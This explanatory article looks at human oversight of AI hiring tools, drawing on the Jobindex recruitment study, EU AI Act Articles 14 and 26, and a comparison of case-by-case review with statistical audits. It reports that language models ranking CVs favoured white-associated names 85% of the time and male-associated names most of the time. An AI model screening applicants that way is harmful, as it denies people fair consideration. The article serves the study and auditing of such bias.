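Human involvement can also make selection more balanced. Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI recommended 100 people from a database of CVs. Recruiters could review these candidates and then search for more, or ignore the AI and do the whole search themselves. Kaya and Bogers measured fairness as the selection rate for women divided by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates.

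| How the candidates were selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.699 |
| Recruiter alone | 0.813 |
| Recruiter with AI, all candidates contacted | 0.854 |
| – those contacted from the AI's list | 0.791 |
| – those found in the recruiter's own search afterwards | 0.876 |

Recruiters contacted a more balanced group than the AI recommended, and the most balanced group came from using the AI and then searching further. The researchers suggest that the AI's list may have improved the later search.

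But recruiters chose when to use the AI, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. The AI's own top recommendations were slightly more balanced for the jobs where recruiters consulted it (0.710) than for all jobs (0.699), so part of the advantage of recruiters and AI working together may come from the kinds of jobs involved. The measure compares women and men across the whole database without accounting for their qualifications, so a ratio below 1 does not prove discrimination.

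The results also do not show that recruiters noticed the AI's bias. Jobindex hid names, photographs and gender in its search results. Recruiters may have corrected some of the imbalance by reading CVs more carefully or using different criteria. This is encouraging for employers because it suggests that a reviewer who searches independently can reduce a bias without detecting it.

### What does Article 14 ask of human overseers?

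The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those that screen job applicants. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after providers meet the Act's other requirements. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system, respond when something seems wrong and remain aware of automation bias.

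Under Article 26, employers and other organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support.

These rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect that month, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

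Laux and Ruschemeier see several difficulties with Article 14. To show that an overseer relied too much on a machine, a court would need to know what the right decision was. In hiring, the provider, the employer and a judge may each have a different standard of fairness. An overseer who applied the provider's 80% rule might still fail to protect applicants' rights, since European discrimination law has depended less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. Even with an agreed standard, one decision would rarely prove automation bias. Courts would probably have to rely on expert witnesses, who could check, for example, whether the overseer had approved applications too quickly to have read them.

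The duty to make people aware of automation bias also falls explicitly on providers, although employers control many of its causes, such as workload and training. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that employers should share the duty, and warn that providers may otherwise only add a notice to the instructions. The experiment by Gaudeul and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that a notice would work, since professionals who knew that an AI might lead them to discriminate followed it as often as a fair one.

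Encouraging overseers to reject a system's advice is risky because they might replace good recommendations with their own prejudices. A provider could design a system this way to avoid blame for automation bias. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that employers often buy AI to make better decisions than people do, then ask people to correct it. The research reviewed in that paper has mixed results on how well people can correct AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor also warns in *TechDispatch 2/2025* (2025) that adding a person to the process does not by itself improve decisions.

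### Checking one case or auditing many

Audits are much better than case-by-case review at finding a consistent bias because auditors look for patterns across many decisions. Suppose an employer has 100 shortlists of seven candidates, chosen from large pools of equally qualified men and women. A reviewer flags any list with six or more men. An auditor counts all 700 places and raises a concern if more than 376 went to men.

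| Chance that each place goes to a man | Reviewer flags a given list | Auditor raises a concern |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (fair) | 6% | 2% |
| 55% | 10% | 74% |
| 60% | 16% | Over 99% |
| 80% | 58% | Over 99% |

If a system gives 60% of places to men, the reviewer would flag few of its lists and could easily attribute each flagged list to chance. The auditor would almost certainly find the bias, with fewer false alarms. Better training could not make the reviewer as accurate as the auditor, because a single list does not contain enough information.

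When real applicants differ in their qualifications, an auditor can test the software with similar CVs under different names. University of Washington researchers compared how three language models ranked CVs and found biases that someone who saw only one ranking could not have detected. The models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. They never favoured Black male-associated names over white male-associated ones.

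Audits can show that women as a group do worse without identifying which woman should have had an interview. They can also miss an error that affects one person, or a few people in different groups. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) therefore sets separate tasks for overseers of an AI that scores recorded interviews: checking individual scores, checking how the system works for groups, and looking for discrimination. A poor recording might lower one applicant's score, while a problem with accents might lower the scores of many people whose first language is not English. Overseers with many applicants and little time could miss either problem.

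Software could help by directing reviewers to the cases most worth checking. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes an automatic fairness monitor that alerts people to possibly unfair outputs. With experience, reviewers might learn to predict when the monitored system will go wrong. But as with other alarms, too many false warnings could lead people to ignore the monitor.

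Auditing the software alone is not enough, because people may add to, remove or reverse its bias. Employers also need to compare the software's recommendations with the final choices and look for patterns in the cases where people overruled it.

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports that few laws require audits. New York City makes companies disclose how their AI hiring systems perform, but GeekWire's *AI overwhelmingly prefers white and male job candidates* reports exemptions if humans remain involved. People in the CV experiment copied the AI so closely that human involvement may not be an effective safeguard.

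Employers also need to know who belongs to which group, and efforts to prevent discrimination can make that harder. In 2021, Jobindex stopped asking new job seekers for their gender so that recruiters could not take it into account. To find out whether recruiters were contacting women less often, Kaya and Bogers had to guess many people's gender from their first names.
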